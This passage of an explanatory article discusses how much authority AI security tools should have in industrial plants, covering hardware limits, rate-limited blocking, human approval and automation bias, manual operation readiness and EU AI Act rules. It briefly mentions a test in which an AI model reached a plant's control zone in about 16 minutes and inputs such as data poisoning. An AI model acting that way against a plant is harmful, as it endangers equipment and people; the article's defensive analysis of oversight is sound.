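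False data can defeat the equipment limit too. If the heater's sensor reads 5 °C too low, an approved setpoint of 78 °C produces a true temperature of 83 °C. A separately wired switch that cuts the power at 80 °C would prevent this if it had its own sensor.

An attacker who takes over the AI platform can remove any checks that run on it. Running the checks in the controller is safer, but the intruders in this year's US attacks disabled shutdowns there, so the limits that are most dangerous to exceed belong in separate hardware.

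Security tools usually block connections instead of changing setpoints, but a plant can limit them in a similar way. It might let a tool block unknown laptops but never a controller or an operator's display. Each block could end after 30 minutes unless a person extended it, and the tool could need approval to make more than two blocks an hour. If each of the 53 false alarms a year from the detector in the earlier example blocked a controller for ten minutes, the controller would be cut off for almost nine hours in total. If the detector could block only unknown laptops, its false alarms would mostly inconvenience contractors.

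An attacker who knew about the limit of two blocks could set off two false alarms and then connect a third device. Staff should therefore get an urgent alert whenever the tool reaches its limit. The limit still makes sense for a plant where wrongly blocking ten devices would do more harm than one intruder could do before someone responds.

### How much authority security experts would give AI

Requiring approval looks like a good compromise, and many security experts prefer it for serious actions. In *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 experts from 23 organisations, most of them senior managers, about which tasks they would give to AI at five levels of autonomy.

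| Level | What the AI does | Tasks the experts gave as examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Supports a human decision | Summarising information about risks, drafting policies |
| 2 | Acts after human approval | Isolating machines or installing patches after a major incident |
| 3 | Acts unless a human vetoes it | Tasks with far-reaching effects or effects that are hard to reverse |
| 4 | Acts and informs a human | Configuring firewalls, testing systems for weaknesses |
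| 5 | Acts without informing anyone each time | Continuous monitoring, managing users' access rights |

Levels 3 to 5 all let AI act alone, but autonomy isn't quite the same as authority. The experts would fully automate monitoring, which changes nothing in a plant. Managing access rights is much riskier, because someone wrongly given an engineer's account might be able to reprogram a controller.

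The experts weighed the benefits of speed against how often the AI might be wrong, how much damage a mistake could do and whether they could undo it. They were more willing to let AI act alone if an attack would be very damaging and they could reverse the response. One noted that ransomware can break out less than an hour after the first infection.

This reasoning makes sense for an office computer, which staff can reconnect after a mistaken block. In a plant, a mistaken block can cause damage that reconnecting doesn't undo. An automatic firewall change, which the experts put at level 4, could cut a pumping station off from the tank it fills and cause a flood before staff restore the connection. The interviews dealt with cybersecurity in general, and the experts were reluctant to give AI much autonomy in critical infrastructure.

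Roch and colleagues also found that using AI for most daily tasks was still hypothetical for these experts, who were interviewed between November 2023 and January 2024. The study is useful evidence of what security managers wanted at that time, but it didn't test whether approval catches an AI system's mistakes.

### Why approval can fail

An approver can accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice because they have seen the machine make mistakes. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace, which sells AI-based detection, described both problems in industrial security at the S4x26 conference. IIoT World reports that she said analysts may distrust a model after false positives even if it does better than manual detection over time. She also warned of confirmation bias, in which analysts favour alerts that fit attack patterns they already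 know and overlook new techniques.

Carignan was giving a practitioner's view, and the article includes no experiment measuring how common these biases are in plants. The interviews with security experts support her point about distrust. Several experts said they built trust by watching a tool perform, and one described a bad trial that discouraged them from using AI for security tasks.

Either habit can persist because an engineer can stop reading the requests and still have an excellent record. Suppose a tool asks an engineer to approve 100 blocks a year. If 98 of the requests are false alarms, an engineer who rejects all 100 is right 98 times but lets two attacks continue. If 98 are correct, an engineer who approves all 100 is also right 98 times but cuts off healthy equipment twice. A more accurate tool would reduce the number of mistakes, but it would also give the engineer fewer reasons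 to check.

A plant could measure how well approval works by inserting wrong requests during drills, with the tool disconnected from the equipment. If engineers approved five out of 20 wrong requests, they would have caught 75% of the mistakes. Engineers who know that a drill is under way will probably be more careful than usual, so the drill would probably overstate how many mistakes they normally catch.

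Carignan argued that training alone can't remove these biases, and recommended adding friction to the process and regularly reviewing what the tools miss. At the water tank, the software might require the engineer to enter the level from the gauge on the side before approving a change to the inlet valve. This would catch a false level that the AI had accepted and the display was showing. Approval gives much less protection if the engineer only clicks a button under the AI's own summary, because the engineer then has no independent information.

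Manual checks also take time. A trip to the gauge might take ten minutes. In the Booz Allen test that Help Net Security described, an AI model went from the perimeter to acting in the control zone in just over 16 minutes. A utility whose only engineer works 40 hours a week has nobody on site for about three-quarters of the week, and an attacker can choose to strike then. Roch and colleagues point out that always requiring manual approval could leave an AI system unable to react in real time.

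One solution is to approve some responses in advance. Engineers could decide during the day which connections the tool may cut at night, after testing that the process stays safe without them. A contractor's remote-access connection is a good candidate, since the plant shouldn't need it to keep water in the tank. Stopping a pump is unsuitable for advance approval unless engineers know it can always stop safely.

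### Whether people can take over

Failsafes and automatic isolation both require the plant to run without something it normally uses. In the SANS State of ICS/OT survey, managers were much more confident that their plants could do this than the people who would do the work. Help Net Security reports that every security leader who answered expected their plant to keep running if attackers fully compromised its office IT. Of these leaders, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated industrial systems, and 62% to manage temporarily with manual controls.

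The practitioners answered a harder question, about running a plant by hand for more than 48 hours. Of them, 15% said they could do so safely and another 34% said they were partly capable. The leaders were a smaller sample, and a plant that loses its office network may still have working controllers. But if 62% of leaders are relying on manual control, the practitioners' answers are a serious warning.

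Losing a security tool shouldn't normally force a plant into manual operation, because the controllers keep running if a detector fails. Manual skills matter much more if the tool can isolate controllers or the supervisory system, because a mistaken block could force operators to run the plant manually, which most practitioners weren't sure they could do.

Plants could rehearse this, but many don't include the people who run them. According to the same survey, leaders required plant managers, frontline engineers and operators to take part in 58% of their industrial security exercises, compared with 83% for the office IT security team. In a useful exercise, operators would run the tank by hand after a simulated block and measure how long they could keep the level safe. If they managed six hours, the plant would have a reason to make every automatic block end well before that.

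### Whether EU law covers security tools

The EU's AI Act places strict duties on high-risk AI systems. These include some safety components (parts that protect people or property) in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. Whether an AI security tool counts as a safety component depends mostly on its purpose. Components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify, according to recital 55, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. The recital lists systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a possible safety component. Recitals explain how to interpret the law but don't create duties by themselves.

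In 2026, the European Union amended the Act to narrow the definition. An AI system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that only assist users or optimise performance do not have one.

These rules don't match the four levels of authority. A tool sold only for cybersecurity may be exempt from the high-risk duties even if it can cut off a controller on its own, while a pressure monitor that only warns operators may be subject to them. A process detector is harder to classify because it often can't distinguish an attack from a fault. If its maker advertises it for detecting both, it is no longer solely a cybersecurity tool.

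AI that optimises production raises a similar problem. It may have no safety function under the amended definition, but if it can write changes back to the control system, it could overheat equipment. The Act's original definition also covered components whose failure endangers people or property, so a maker can't rely on the AI's stated purpose without checking how the amended law treats such failures.

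Security features built into regulated products may be classified as high-risk by a different route. *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*, an article from Digital Watch, describes a document in which the European Commission expected AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices to count as high-risk because of the rules on radio equipment. The Commission explains that a product's AI safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs an assessment by an outside body. The document predates the 2026 amendment, so its interpretation may no longer hold.

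Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, and to inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't name prompt injection, though injected text could reasonably count as such an input. Makers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. The article sets no minimum recall or maximum number of false alarms, so a detector could comply and still raise more false alarms than a small utility can handle.

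Makers can meet the cybersecurity requirements by following the EU's general security law for digital products, according to the European Commission's *Recital 77*. They must meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duties apply from August 2, 2028. Even then, the Act may not require these protections for a tool intended solely for cybersecurity, but a plant that buys one can write similar requirements into the contract, along with a limit on false alarms.
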